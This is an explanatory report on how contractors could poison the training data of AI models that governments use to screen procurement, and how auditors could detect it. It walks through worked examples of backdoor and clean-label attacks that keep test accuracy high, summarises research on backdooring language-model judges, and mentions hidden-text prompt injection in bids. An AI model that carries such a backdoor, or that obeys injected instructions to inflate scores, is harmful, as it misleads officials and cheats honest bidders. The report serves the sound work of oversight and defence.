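# Data poisoning by contractors in AI systems used for public procurement, and how oversight bodies could detect it

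## Procurement models, contractors and data poisoning

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by governments. It accounts for about 13% of GDP in OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Governments now use AI to flag suspicious tenders, score bids, vet suppliers and summarise long proposals. A procurement model is an AI model whose output informs a government purchasing decision.

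Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from, so that the model behaves as the attacker wishes. Procurement is exposed to it because the models used to evaluate contractors (firms that sell to the government, or seek to) learn largely from records of those contractors' past bids, and sometimes a contractor built the model.

### What the models do

Much of the public record concerns bid rigging, in which firms that should be competing agree in advance who will win. A typical device is the cover bid, an offer priced to lose. A cover bid can look careful and complete, so a buying office looking at one tender is unlikely to notice it. The pattern shows up only across many tenders. *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a policy paper by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes screening tools in Britain, Spain, Brazil and South Korea. South Korea's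 competition authority has run one since 2006.

Spain has published an unusually full account of BRAVA, a tool used by its national competition authority, the CNMC. BRAVA classifies the bids in a tender as "collusive" or "competitive". A "collusive" result gives investigators a lead but carries no penalty, and they still have to find the evidence. *Levelling the playing field?*, a survey of such tools by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the CNMC's president said in February 2026 that BRAVA had already contributed to cases that ended in sanctions.

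In Spain's contribution to the OECD's *Latin American and Caribbean Competition Forum* (2024), CNMC staff put BRAVA's success rate in tests at 90% or more. Suppose the rate is 90% for both collusive and competitive bids, and that 2% of bids are collusive (the CMA assumes that rigging affects 2% of British procurement). Out of 1,000 bids, the model would flag 18 of the 20 collusive ones and 98 of the 980 competitive ones. About five in six flags would be false alarms, which is a good reason to keep a human investigator in charge.

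Brazil's Comptroller General runs a broader system called Alice, which scans notices, bids and contracts across the federal agencies and raises alerts under about 40 types of risk. According to the OECD, in 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits, on contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. Officials decide what to do about an alert. Between 2019 and 2022, alerts led to the suspension or cancellation of bids worth around €1.5 billion.

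Bulgaria's national audit office is introducing ODIS, an assistant that runs on BgGPT, a Bulgarian large language model (a model trained on very large amounts of text to read and write prose). ODIS retrieves documents from the state's procurement platform, suggests answers to auditors' questions and flags possible breaches of the law. Only the auditors decide whether a breach occurred, and active use should begin in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *The Bulgarian National Audit Office to introduce AI in procurement audits*.

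Bid scoring is the use of AI closest to the award decision, but the evidence about it is more limited. Valiance Solutions, an Indian software firm, claims in a press release carried by The Tribune, *Valiance Solutions Launches Tender Intelligence, an Enterprise SaaS for Government Procurement*, that its product has processed more than 16,000 bids at a state-owned oil company with over 98.7% accuracy. In the United States, an Army analyst ran three real proposals through an AI platform during a live competition, and the matter went to court, according to the National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*. American rules require the official who picks the winner to exercise "independent judgment", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*. They do not address how far evaluators may rely on AI before that decision, according to Federal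 News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026).

Albania's plan is closer to supplier vetting. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, with responsibility for public procurement. Under his latest plan, AI would analyse risk and Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reported that Rama has also insisted Diella will not take final decisions. These are still mostly intentions, and a year after the appointment the head of the procurement agency described the project as still in development, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

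In each of these systems a person formally decides, but mainly on the cases the model presents. Alice's 203 audits amount to about one for every 940 acquisitions it processed. An acquisition that raises no alert may get no second look unless a rival complains or an auditor happens to pick it, so a firm with something to hide benefits from avoiding alerts.

### How the models learn

BRAVA is a model that learns from tables. The CNMC's database held more than 3.5 million contracts in 2024, including the losing bids, which most such databases lack. Each row, or record, is one bid in one tender. The columns that the model uses as inputs are called features. They include more than 20 statistical screens, which are calculations that other research or the CNMC's own experience has linked to collusion, and information from the commercial registry about who owns and runs each firm. Another column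 holds the label, which is the answer attached to the record. Bids from tenders where collusion has come to light are labelled "collusive", and the CNMC adds bids it considers competitive for contrast.

Fitting is the step that connects features to labels, and an invented example makes it concrete. A roads ministry has records of 10,000 past tenders, of which 400 carry the label "irregular" and the rest "clean". Its model uses a single feature, the spread of the bids: their standard deviation as a percentage of their average. Bids of £100,000, £104,000 and £105,000 have a spread of 2.6%. Bids of £100,000, £118,000 and £127,000 have a spread of 12%. In this ministry's records the irregular tenders tend to have narrow spreads. The model computes

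z = a + b × spread

probability of irregularity = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and fitting is a search for the values of a and b that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels across all 10,000 records. If the search settles on a = 1 and b = −0.4, the first tender gets a probability of 49% and the second gets 2%. An official might then look into every tender above, say, 30%.

The model's weights, a and b, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine its output. The architecture is the design that fixes how many weights there are and how they combine. The ministry's architecture fits on two lines, and the minus sign on b shows that the model treats narrow spreads as suspicious. Few real models are this easy to read. A random forest, another common design, takes a vote among many branching sets of yes-or-no questions. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention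 Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025), also for catching cartels, tests a neural network that works on a web of connected items and learns how much each connection should count, using data from 13 markets in seven countries.

Before anyone relies on a model, its builders test it on labelled records that they held back from training. BRAVA's 90% comes from such a test. The test measures agreement with the labels, which come from the same source as the training labels. If somebody has corrupted the labels at that source, the score can stay high.

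Developers first pretrain a large language model on a very large amount of unlabelled text, much of it from the internet and only partly checked. During pretraining, the model's weights (often billions of them) are adjusted to make it better at predicting the next word. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as past proposals paired with evaluators' written assessments. They often add a round in which people rate the model's answers and the ratings are used to adjust the weights. A contractor would find it hard to have much effect on a specific purchasing task through pretraining text alone. The fine-tuning dataset is a likelier route because it is small and narrow, and in procurement its text may well come from contractors.

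### What counts as poisoning

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, defines poisoning as intentional and places it in the training phase. An attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to change its output only in particular cases. The most selective form is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model performs normally on all other inputs.

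Honest labelling errors are not poisoning, because nobody intends them. They are also common, and typing mistakes are only one cause. Research that the CMA cites suggests that competition authorities discover fewer than one cartel in five. Some of the bids that a database labels as competitive therefore probably came from undetected cartels, and a model trained on them will learn to treat similar bids as competitive. This error helps the same firms that a poisoner would want to help, so an auditor who finds wrong labels that favour a cartel has found a problem with the data, but not proof that someone poisoned it.

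Bias inherited from past awards counts as poisoning only if someone skewed the data on purpose. If officials spent a decade favouring large incumbent firms, a model that scores bids by their similarity to past winning bids will go on favouring such firms, even if every record is accurate. The OECD warns that skewed training data can have this effect.

Hiding instructions in a bid is prompt injection rather than data poisoning, because it happens after the model has been trained. A bidder might add white text on a white page telling any language model that reads the proposal to rate it as excellent. This leaves the model's weights unchanged and, if it works at all, affects only the assessment of that document. Mondaq's *Can Local Governments In Western Australia Use AI To Assess Tenders* raises a milder concern, that bidders may "curate" their answers to suit an AI. Evasion, in which a cartel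 works out what a model flags and bids to avoid it, also happens after training. In the invented ministry, a cartel that widened its spreads to 12% would be evading the model, while one that got 200 of the 400 "irregular" labels changed to "clean" would be poisoning it. The distinction matters to auditors because they can find a hidden instruction by reading the bid, whereas a poisoned model can misjudge a bid that has nothing wrong in it.

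Data poisoning is closely related to what Hershkovitz calls model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's weights directly, for example by tampering with a pretrained model before it is fine-tuned for government use. The model can then be corrupt even if the training data is clean.

Neither Hershkovitz nor El País (Uruguay) gives an example of a contractor poisoning a procurement model. Hershkovitz describes four representative cases of data poisoning, none involving procurement: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, attacks on Wikipedia and on a large image dataset, a Russian-linked network of websites, and a research study on a model for dosing the drug warfarin. El País reports that Albanian prosecutors accuse officials of the agency that developed Diella, a procurement model, of rigging tenders for a criminal group, but that there is no indication so far that anyone used Diella itself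 for wrongdoing. The concern about contractors is therefore an inference from how these models learn and who works on their data.

### What contractors stand to gain

Bidders are contractors whose offers or past contracts the model judges, and they create part of its training data by bidding. A firm with a weak offer wants a corrupted model to give it a better score or flag its rivals, while a cartel wants the model to flag nothing. In a demolition case that the CMA decided in 2023, ten firms had rigged bids for 19 contracts worth over £150 million in total. One had told a rival to price "some 8% to 10% above" its own tender. The fines came to more than £60 million, so a model that had learned to treat price gaps of 8% to 10% as ordinary competition would have been worth a lot to the firms.

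The vendor, the contractor that builds or supplies the model, has the most control. India is choosing a vendor for a platform that will draft tender documents and recommend eligibility criteria, drawing on past procurement records. The winner will design, deploy and maintain the whole system, while officials approve its output, according to the Free Press Journal's *Five Firms Shortlisted For Govt AI Procurement Platform*. The shortlisted firms also belong to a panel whose members can compete for other government AI work. This arrangement is ordinary and implies no wrongdoing, but a vendor in one tender may be a bidder in the next. A corrupt vendor could bias the criteria before any bid arrived, or sell favourable treatment to others. Vendors also have a reason to doctor the test records even when no particular tender is at stake, because a model that does well in its acceptance test gets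 paid for and renewed.

Subcontractors do the less visible work of labelling records, cleaning data and hosting systems. Hershkovitz lists outsourced datasets and crowdsourced labelling among the ways an attacker can get in. A labelling firm may care little who wins a road contract, but someone who does care could pay it to tamper with the data. A bidder's subcontractor, such as a paving firm that works for one large builder, gains whenever that builder wins.

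### Who checks

Oversight bodies are the public institutions that check procurement from outside the buying office. National audit offices, also called supreme audit institutions, examine whether spending was lawful and efficient. Portugal's court of audit, for example, reviews procurements before, during and after the award. An inspector general looks for fraud and waste in a particular department or agency. Competition authorities look for collusion between bidders. In the United States, inspectors general from several agencies work with antitrust prosecutors and the FBI in the Procurement Collusion Strike Force, which opened more than 145 criminal investigations in its first five years.

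Auditors and competition authorities can both miss a poisoned model. An audit of legality checks whether officials followed the procedure, and they may have followed it exactly. The competition authority may never open a case, because the screen that should have prompted one raised no alert.

Audit offices have begun to examine AI. Twelve of them, including those of Albania and Switzerland, compared their governments' readiness for AI in the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint exercise under EUROSAI, the European organisation of audit institutions. The audit used more than 92 questions on subjects including budgets and information security. All the countries reported a shortage of AI experts and relied on outside cloud providers, and most also got some or all of their language tools from outside suppliers.

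Oversight bodies also use contractors. The CNMC says its own staff built BRAVA, but in April 2025 it awarded a contract for developing and maintaining AI applications (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). Price accounted for 45% of the marks for bids, and the quality-control plan for 10%.

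## How a contractor could poison the training data

To poison a procurement model, a contractor has to add to or change its training data, or get someone else to do it. An auditor therefore needs to know who supplied each part of the data, who could change it afterwards, and what trace a change would leave.

### Routes into the data

Ordinary paperwork is the route open to the most people. Bidders write their own bids and invoices, the buying office files them, and years later the files become training records. A bidder can therefore influence features such as its prices, delivery terms and proposal wording, but usually not the label, because an official, a court or a competition authority decides whether a contract was irregular. Performance reports can be an exception, because the contractor writes its own label if it drafts the report, a busy official signs it, and the model's builders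 treat a good report as a "clean" label.

Paperwork is easy to trace because documents carry a name and a date, and the buying office and the payment office may each hold a copy. This establishes who submitted a document, but not whether its contents are true. Robles (2026), in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, reported an American payment dispute in which an appeals board found that a contractor may have done what the title describes. The case did not involve data poisoning, but a false invoice that nobody catches stays in the archive with the true ones, and a later model may learn from it.

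Outsourced labelling gives a contractor's staff direct control of the labels, because they read the case files and decide which past contracts to call irregular. For a language model, they write example assessments or rate the model's answers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how an attacker could add a few examples to those ratings so that a trigger phrase earns a high reward, a link that later training then builds into the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. It adds that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the public web. An auditor can ask for a log of who set each label and when. Even without a log, the auditor can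 check the labels against the case files, which the government usually still has.

A vendor that assembles its own dataset controls the features, the labels and which records are included. If it left out a favoured firm's irregular contracts, that firm would look safer even though every remaining record was accurate. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all the research concerns inserting or replacing text, and it describes poisoning by deletion as understudied. The only record of what the vendor left out may be in the vendor's own files.

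Sometimes the government supplies the dataset and the vendor only trains the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, point out that the customer can then test the finished model on records the trainer never saw. A dishonest trainer therefore has to keep accuracy high on those records, which rules out crude sabotage but still allows a backdoor.

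Many vendors buy or download a pretrained base model or a ready-made dataset, which may have been poisoned by someone who had never heard of the agency that ends up using it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted text in public code repositories that later became part of the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and that users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that an attacker can buy expired addresses and so change what later users download. A version number and a checksum (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) can establish which file the vendor used, but not what its makers put in it or whether a poisoned model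 generated some of it.

Retraining gives all these parties another chance to poison the data. Procurement models need updates because prices, firms and rules change, and an acceptance test from before the launch does not cover the new version. Retraining can also add false labels without any further action by the attacker. If an agency labels a contract "clean" whenever nobody has found fault with it, a contract that the model wrongly passes will probably get no investigation and will become a "clean" example in the next round.

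Cinà and colleagues describe how a firm could turn a customer's spam filter against a rival. The filter learns from new mail, so the firm floods the customer with spam containing the rival's name until the filter treats the name itself as a sign of spam. In procurement, a firm might similarly file many complaints about a competitor, if the agency's system is updated with data that counts complaints as evidence of irregularity. An auditor can look for this by comparing the datasets from before and after an update, provided the agency kept both.

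Some newer models have no retraining step. A tabular foundation model receives a table of labelled examples along with the case it has to judge, and infers the pattern from them when it runs. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor planted by poisoning those examples. An agency that uses such a model should treat the examples as training data, even if the vendor truthfully says it has not retrained anything.

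### Ranking the routes

Auditors will rarely have time to examine every route equally, so it helps to know how much each kind of control helps an attacker. Tong and colleagues tested this on a language model that judges other models' answers. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls their work the first formal study of backdoors in such judges.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, to score answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of the training examples. Then they gave it answers to 80 questions, all containing the trigger. The answers were bad: GPT-4o-mini, a separate model from OpenAI, gave them about 1.6 on average. With a rare word as the trigger, the judge's average scores were:

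| What the attacker controlled | Score before poisoning | Score after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 |
| Text and labels | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| Text, labels and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 |

Results were less consistent for subtler triggers. They did not work for an attacker who controlled only the text. One of them, based on writing style, worked better when the attacker controlled the text and labels (4.62) than when the attacker had full control (4.00).

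An auditor can learn little about procurement from the scores themselves. Even before poisoning, the judge was weak, giving the same score as GPT-4o-mini only 42.5% of the time, and answers to chat questions are very different from a 200-page proposal for a bridge. The general order is more likely to carry over, because an attacker who controls only the text has to rely on others to give it a good label. When Tong and colleagues put the trigger in the scoring rubric instead of the answer, with full control, the average score still rose from 1.48 to 4.44, which matters where a vendor also drafts the evaluation criteria.

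An auditor can reasonably rank the parties first by their control over the training data, meaning whether each could write features, write labels and choose which records to include. If two parties have similar control, the one whose changes would be harder to trace ranks higher. Motive also matters, but the lack of an obvious motive is a poor reason to clear a party, because someone could have bribed it.

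Suppose the invented roads ministry now buys a larger tender-risk model, trained on 40,000 past contracts. The vendor assembles the dataset from the ministry's archive, adds ownership data from a data broker, and retrains the model every year. A labelling firm reads the case files and marks each contract "irregular" or "clean". Each record includes a delivery code, which the bidder picks from a list on the bid form. An unusual delivery code appears in 120 of the contracts (0.3%), all of which were irregular but labelled "clean".

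The auditor does not know about the 120 contracts yet, but can already ask who would be able to pair a feature such as the code with a false label:

| Rank | Route | Could write the code? | Could write the label? | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vendor's dataset | Yes | Yes | Ministry's archive and case files |
| 2 | Labelling firm | No, but may see it | Yes | Case files |
| 3 | Yearly retraining | Yes, through new bids | Partly, if "clean" only means that nobody found fault | Last year's dataset |
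| 4 | Bids | Yes | No | Ministry's archive |
| 5 | Bought ownership data | No | No | Company registry |

Bids rank fourth only if the bidder acts alone. A bidder that picks the code and bribes one person at the labelling firm has all the control it needs. The archive would then match the dataset, so the auditor would have to open the case files to find anything wrong.

An auditor's order of checks would differ for other systems. CNMC staff built BRAVA themselves, so an auditor would start with the authority's own labels and the bids. Bulgaria's ODIS runs on an existing language model, BgGPT, so an auditor would check the base model earlier.

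### What the attacker wants

An attacker may simply want to make the model worse. Cinà and colleagues describe the basic method of swapping labels between classes so that the model draws the line between them in the wrong place. A cartel might hope to make a ministry abandon a screen by causing it to raise useless alerts. But the attack takes many false labels, and a test on sound records will expose the damage. Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks sabotage and consider them relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance, though a ministry that never follows up its alerts will not notice that they have got worse.

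Changing how the model classifies one firm takes much less tampering. Suppose a builder has 30 past contracts in the data, 12 of them irregular, and someone relabels the 12 as clean. A model that uses the firm's registration number, or a combination of features that identifies it (such as region, size and owners), will learn to classify that builder's contracts as clean. Fendley and colleagues note that this kind of attack needs no trigger. The attacker changes only labels, and the finished model misclassifies records that nobody has altered, so the builder can keep bidding as before. A rival could also have some of the builder's clean contracts marked irregular. An auditor who suspects the builder can feasibly check the labels, because there are only 30 case files to read.

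A backdoor is more flexible because it works for anyone who knows the trigger, so a corrupt vendor could sell the trigger to several bidders. Those bidders get normal scores without the trigger, so re-running their old contracts through the model may reveal nothing. A backdoor is harder to use against a rival because the trigger has to get into the rival's bid. Tong and colleagues made a judge model give a competitor the lowest score almost every time, but in their scenario the competitor had unknowingly downloaded a poisoned model that put the trigger in its answers. A bidder that writes its own proposal is safer, unless a consultant or subcontractor writes part of it.

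The remaining aim is to make the model leak rivals' confidential data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoning can do this. The attacker adds mislabelled copies of the target's record. If the true record is also in the training data, it contradicts the copies and measurably changes the model's output.

One experiment used a table of 48,842 people and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The attacker knew everything in a person's record except their gender. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the attack correctly identified 1% of the women without poisoning and 30% with 16 poisoned copies of each target. Another experiment hid six-digit secrets in the training text of small language models. An attacker who could choose the text just before a secret and insert 64 poisoned passages needed a median of 230 guesses to find it, compared with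 9,018 without poisoning.

A bidder that wanted to learn a rival's unit prices would have a harder time. It would already need to know most of the rival's record, though published award notices might supply some of it. It would also have to query the model and see its numerical confidence, which a bidder that learns only whether it won cannot do. A vendor can do this, but doesn't need to if it holds the training data.

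A cartel might want to know whether the training data contains a particular one of its old tenders, labelled "collusive", which would mean that the authority had detected the collusion. Tramèr and colleagues tested this kind of question on a model that classifies photographs. Allowing one false positive in 1,000, they correctly recognised 7% of the training images without poisoning and 59% with eight poisoned copies of each. These experiments did not use procurement records, and the cartel would still need to query the model.

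### How the invented model learns a false rule

The ministry's dataset shows how a backdoor forms. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model uses only two features: whether a contract has warning signs (such as a single bidder and a steep price rise after the award) and whether it has the unusual delivery code.

| Group | Contracts | Labelled "irregular" |
|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 37,880 | 380 (1%) |
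| Warning signs, ordinary code | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) |
| Warning signs, unusual code | 120 | 0 |

The model computes

z = a + b × warning + c × code

and turns z into a probability with the same formula as the ministry's earlier model. Here "warning" and "code" are 1 if the contract has them and 0 if not.

The 39,880 contracts without the unusual code determine a and b. Setting a = −4.6 gives a contract without warning signs a probability of 1%, and adding b = 6 raises this to 80% for a contract with warning signs. Both probabilities match the labels.

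Now add the 120. While c is still 0, the model gives each of them 80%, but their labels correspond to 0%. The gap is 0.8 per contract, or 96 in total, and fitting changes the weights to close such gaps. Lowering a or b would help with the 120 but spoil the predictions for thousands of other contracts. Lowering c affects only the 120, so nearly all of the correction goes there:

| c | Probability for the 120 contracts | Total gap |
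|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 96 |
| −2 | 35% | 43 |
| −4 | 7% | 8 |
| −4.6 | 4% | 4.7 |

Without a penalty, the fitting process would keep lowering c, because no contract with the code is labelled "irregular". Fitting software commonly adds a penalty for large weights, which pulls c back towards zero. At a common setting, the strength of this pull equals the size of c, and it balances the downward pull from the data when c is about −4.6.

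The model now treats the code as a sign of low risk. A new contract with warning signs gets a risk score of 80% if it has an ordinary code and 4% if it has the unusual one. A random forest can produce much the same result by adding a yes-or-no question about the code after the one about warning signs.

The poisoning barely changes the model's accuracy. Suppose the ministry held back another 10,000 contracts for testing, in the same proportions, and flags any contract the model scores above 50%. The poisoned model raises 100 false alarms, misses 95 irregular contracts that show no warning signs, and misses the 30 that have the code. These 225 errors give it a true accuracy of 97.75%. A model trained on correct labels would catch the 30 and score 98.05%.

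The ministry would not see even this small difference if the same labelling firm labelled the test records, because the firm would mark the 30 contracts with the code "clean" there too. The poisoned model would then score 98.05% and the sound one 97.75%, so a ministry choosing between them on its own test would pick the poisoned model.

### What experiments on tables found

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) ran experiments close to the ministry's case, using a method they call TabDoor. Their attacker could read and change training records but knew nothing about the model's weights or architecture. The team attacked three neural networks designed for tables, and then XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The data came from public datasets on forests, particle physics, loans and astronomy, with between 100,000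 and 11 million records each.

In most combinations, the backdoor worked on nearly 100% of the records containing the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary records hardly changed. The amount of poison needed varied widely. For one network trained on the forest data, 37 records (0.01%) were enough. Triggers made of values already common in the data needed up to 3%, and even at that rate the backdoor in one network trained on the astronomy data worked only 90% of the time on average. The ministry's 0.3% falls within this range.

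Of the four datasets, the loan records most resemble procurement data. Predicting which loans go bad is hard, and even the unpoisoned models were right only about two-thirds of the time, yet the backdoors generally worked. Procurement archives are messier than any of these datasets. Officials mistype codes, offices use the same code differently, and labels change when a cartel is discovered. These inconsistencies might weaken a backdoor, but they would also provide an innocent explanation for a strange pattern of codes.

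Many archives mix categories, such as delivery codes, with numbers, such as prices. *CatBack* (2025) attacks tables of this kind and reports much better results than the earlier TabDoor, especially on complex datasets. This is the paper's assessment of its own method, but it gives auditors no reason to think that mixed tables are safer.

### Poison with correct labels

The 120 false labels are the weak point of the attack on the ministry, because anyone who opens one of those case files will find an irregular contract marked "clean". Fendley and colleagues define a clean-label attack as one in which a human labeller would judge the label on every altered record to be correct, so checking the labels in this way would not expose it.

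The model would be the same if the cartel had carried out those 120 contracts honestly, provided they showed warning signs for innocent reasons (only one firm works in the area, and a flood raised the costs) and the cartel chose the unusual code for all of them. The dataset would contain the same rows, with warning signs, the unusual code and the label "clean". The cartel's next rigged contract would therefore still get 4% if it had the code.

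Manual review usually compares the label with the file one record at a time. Here the label is right in all 120 cases, and the code is a valid choice from the ministry's own list. No single file shows the pattern across the records that poisons the data, or the cartel's reason for creating it. Finding the pattern would not prove an attack, since a supplier might have an honest reason to use an unusual delivery method.

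This method is safer for the attacker but needs more records, or more suitable ones. If the 120 honest contracts had shown no warning signs, the model would already have given them 1%. The total gap would have been 1.2 instead of 96, c would have stopped at about −0.6, and a rigged contract with the code would still have got 68%. In Pleiter and colleagues' tests on the forest data, the network that needed 37 falsely labelled records needed 121 correctly labelled ones. On the loan and physics data, clean-label attacks needed about twice the poisoning rate of attacks with false labels. Some clean-label attacks failed, particularly with the largest network on data that had more than two classes.

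Clean-label attacks matter to auditors mainly because a bidder can attempt one without access to the labels. Tong and colleagues tested an attacker who could change only the text, and so could only add the trigger to answers that already deserved the top score. The attack had modest success with an obvious trigger and none with subtle ones.

### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that very large models were fairly safe. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested that assumption in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training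 set.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The backdoor was crude. It made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and otherwise the model wrote normally. The model did not favour anyone, give a false assessment or conceal what it was doing. This backdoor would be useless to a bidder, because officials would notice at once if an AI evaluator answered a proposal with gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The experiment therefore does not establish that 250 web pages could win anyone a contract. Teaching a model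 to overrate one firm's proposals might take more documents, and the bidder would have to plant them before it knew which model the ministry would buy.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to procurement. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, both in Llama and in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. This backdoor changed the model's decision from refusing to complying, which is closer to changing a bid's score than making a model produce gibberish. However, the experiments used short requests, not proposals and evaluation criteria.

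Tong and colleagues' judge is closer still, because its output was a score. With full control of the data, they poisoned 1% of the training examples, about 1,000, and raised the average score for bad answers from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand past assessments would have a much smaller dataset, and nobody has shown how many of those assessments an attacker would need to corrupt.

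The ministry's tender-risk model is much simpler than a language model, but the size of its training archive offers no protection either. The figure of 40,000 is not used to calculate c, so c would still settle at about −4.6 if the archive had ten times as many ordinary contracts and the same 120 poisoned ones. Correctly labelled irregular contracts with the same code would help, though perhaps not enough. Forty of them would raise the probability for a rigged contract from 4% to about 27%, still below the ministry's threshold.

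An auditor should therefore be wary of any tolerance stated as a percentage. A rule that accepts a dataset if at least 99.9% of its records are sound allows 40 bad records in 40,000 but 400 in 400,000, which is more than three times as many as the attacker in this example needed.

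## Checking the training data

Suppose the ministry's vendor agrees to an audit and hands over a file of 40,000 past contracts. A dishonest vendor could withhold the data it trained on and hand over a clean file instead, so the auditor has to find out which data the vendor used before looking for false records in it.

### Establishing which data the vendor used

A provenance record shows where each piece of training data came from, who changed it and when. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit software security foundation, recommends recording the origin and version of each dataset, the steps that altered it, the suppliers responsible and a hash of each file. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same checksum. If the dataset is only a list of web addresses, the hash has to cover the content at each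 address.

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, designed a system called VAMP that puts these records into a form outsiders can check. It works in four steps:

1. The creator of a dataset computes its hash or, if the dataset is large, a hash for each chunk of it.
2. The creator writes the hashes into a manifest (a small file of details about the dataset) and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
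3. Before training, the model's builder recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. The training software has manifests too.
4. After training, the builder signs a manifest for the model, with pointers back to the manifests of the datasets that went into it.

VAMP also enters the manifests in a ledger, a shared log that preserves the order of entries. The date on a signature comes from the signer's own clock, which the signer can set wrong. A vendor that put together a tidy dataset after hearing about the audit could backdate its signature, but could not move the manifest to an earlier place in the ledger.

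The ministry would sign its archive before sending it out, the labelling firm would sign its labels on delivery, and the vendor would sign the final dataset. If a label in the final dataset differed from the one the firm delivered, the auditor would know to question the vendor. If each hash covered 100 records, a mismatch would narrow the search to 100 contracts.

But every hash will match if the labelling firm wrote the 120 false labels before signing. Stokes and colleagues also assume the computers that create and store the manifests are secure, which is doubtful if a dishonest vendor runs them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite and a rule that more than one person must approve any change to a dataset.

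The link from the model to its dataset is also only a claim signed by the vendor. OWASP warns that false or incomplete claims about origin make these records less useful, and proving that a model was trained on a given dataset takes additional techniques.

### Comparing the dataset with government records

The auditor next uses the contract numbers to match the file against the government's own award and payment records, looking for rows with no matching award, which are typing errors or inventions, and awards with no matching row, which are contracts that somebody left out. If 2% of all contracts are missing but 30% of one builder's are, the vendor should explain the difference. Hashes cannot reveal omissions made before anyone signed.

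Payment records are especially useful because the treasury creates them. A contractor can submit a false invoice, but it cannot change how much money left the treasury's account. The auditor can therefore recompute a feature such as the price rise after the award and compare the result with the vendor's figure. A match is weaker evidence where the government's record repeats what the contractor wrote, as it may for a delivery date.

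Labels are harder to check this way because award notices do not show whether a contract was irregular. Court judgments, competition decisions and old audit reports show this for a minority of contracts. The auditor should start with any contract that is labelled "clean" in the dataset but that a court found to be rigged.

All 120 of the ministry's poisoned rows would pass the comparison, because only their labels are false.

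### Re-labelling a sample

To check labels in general, reviewers have to open case files and decide each case again. They should not see the existing label, the model's score or the name of the person who labelled the file. A reviewer with a 200-page file may be tempted to agree with a label that already reads "clean". Ideally two people read each file separately, and a third settles any disagreement.

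The ministry's auditor can afford to re-label 500 files, and draws them at random. Since 0.3% of the records are poisoned, each file drawn has a 99.7% chance of not being one of them. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 120 is

1 − 0.997^500 ≈ 78%

For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 1,000 files.

The reviewer must also recognise the poisoned record. If reviewers notice 80% of irregular contracts, the chance of finding at least one falls from 78% to 70%, and if they notice half, it falls to 53%. The auditor can measure the share they notice by adding some contracts already proven irregular, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they catch. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar method, which they call canary testing, for checking whether automatic data filters work.

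Finding one false label may not help much. The sample will contain 1.5 poisoned records on average. If the labelling firm also makes honest mistakes in 1% of files, the sample will contain about five of those too, and a poisoned record will look like one more mistake.

A more selective sample works better for the same effort. Suppose 25 feature values, including the unusual delivery code, each appear in fewer than 1% of the records. The auditor could read 20 files for each value, again 500 in total, or pick ten suppliers and read 50 files for each. Suppose the ministry has 500 suppliers, and the cartel is four firms that each won 200 contracts, including 30 of the poisoned ones.

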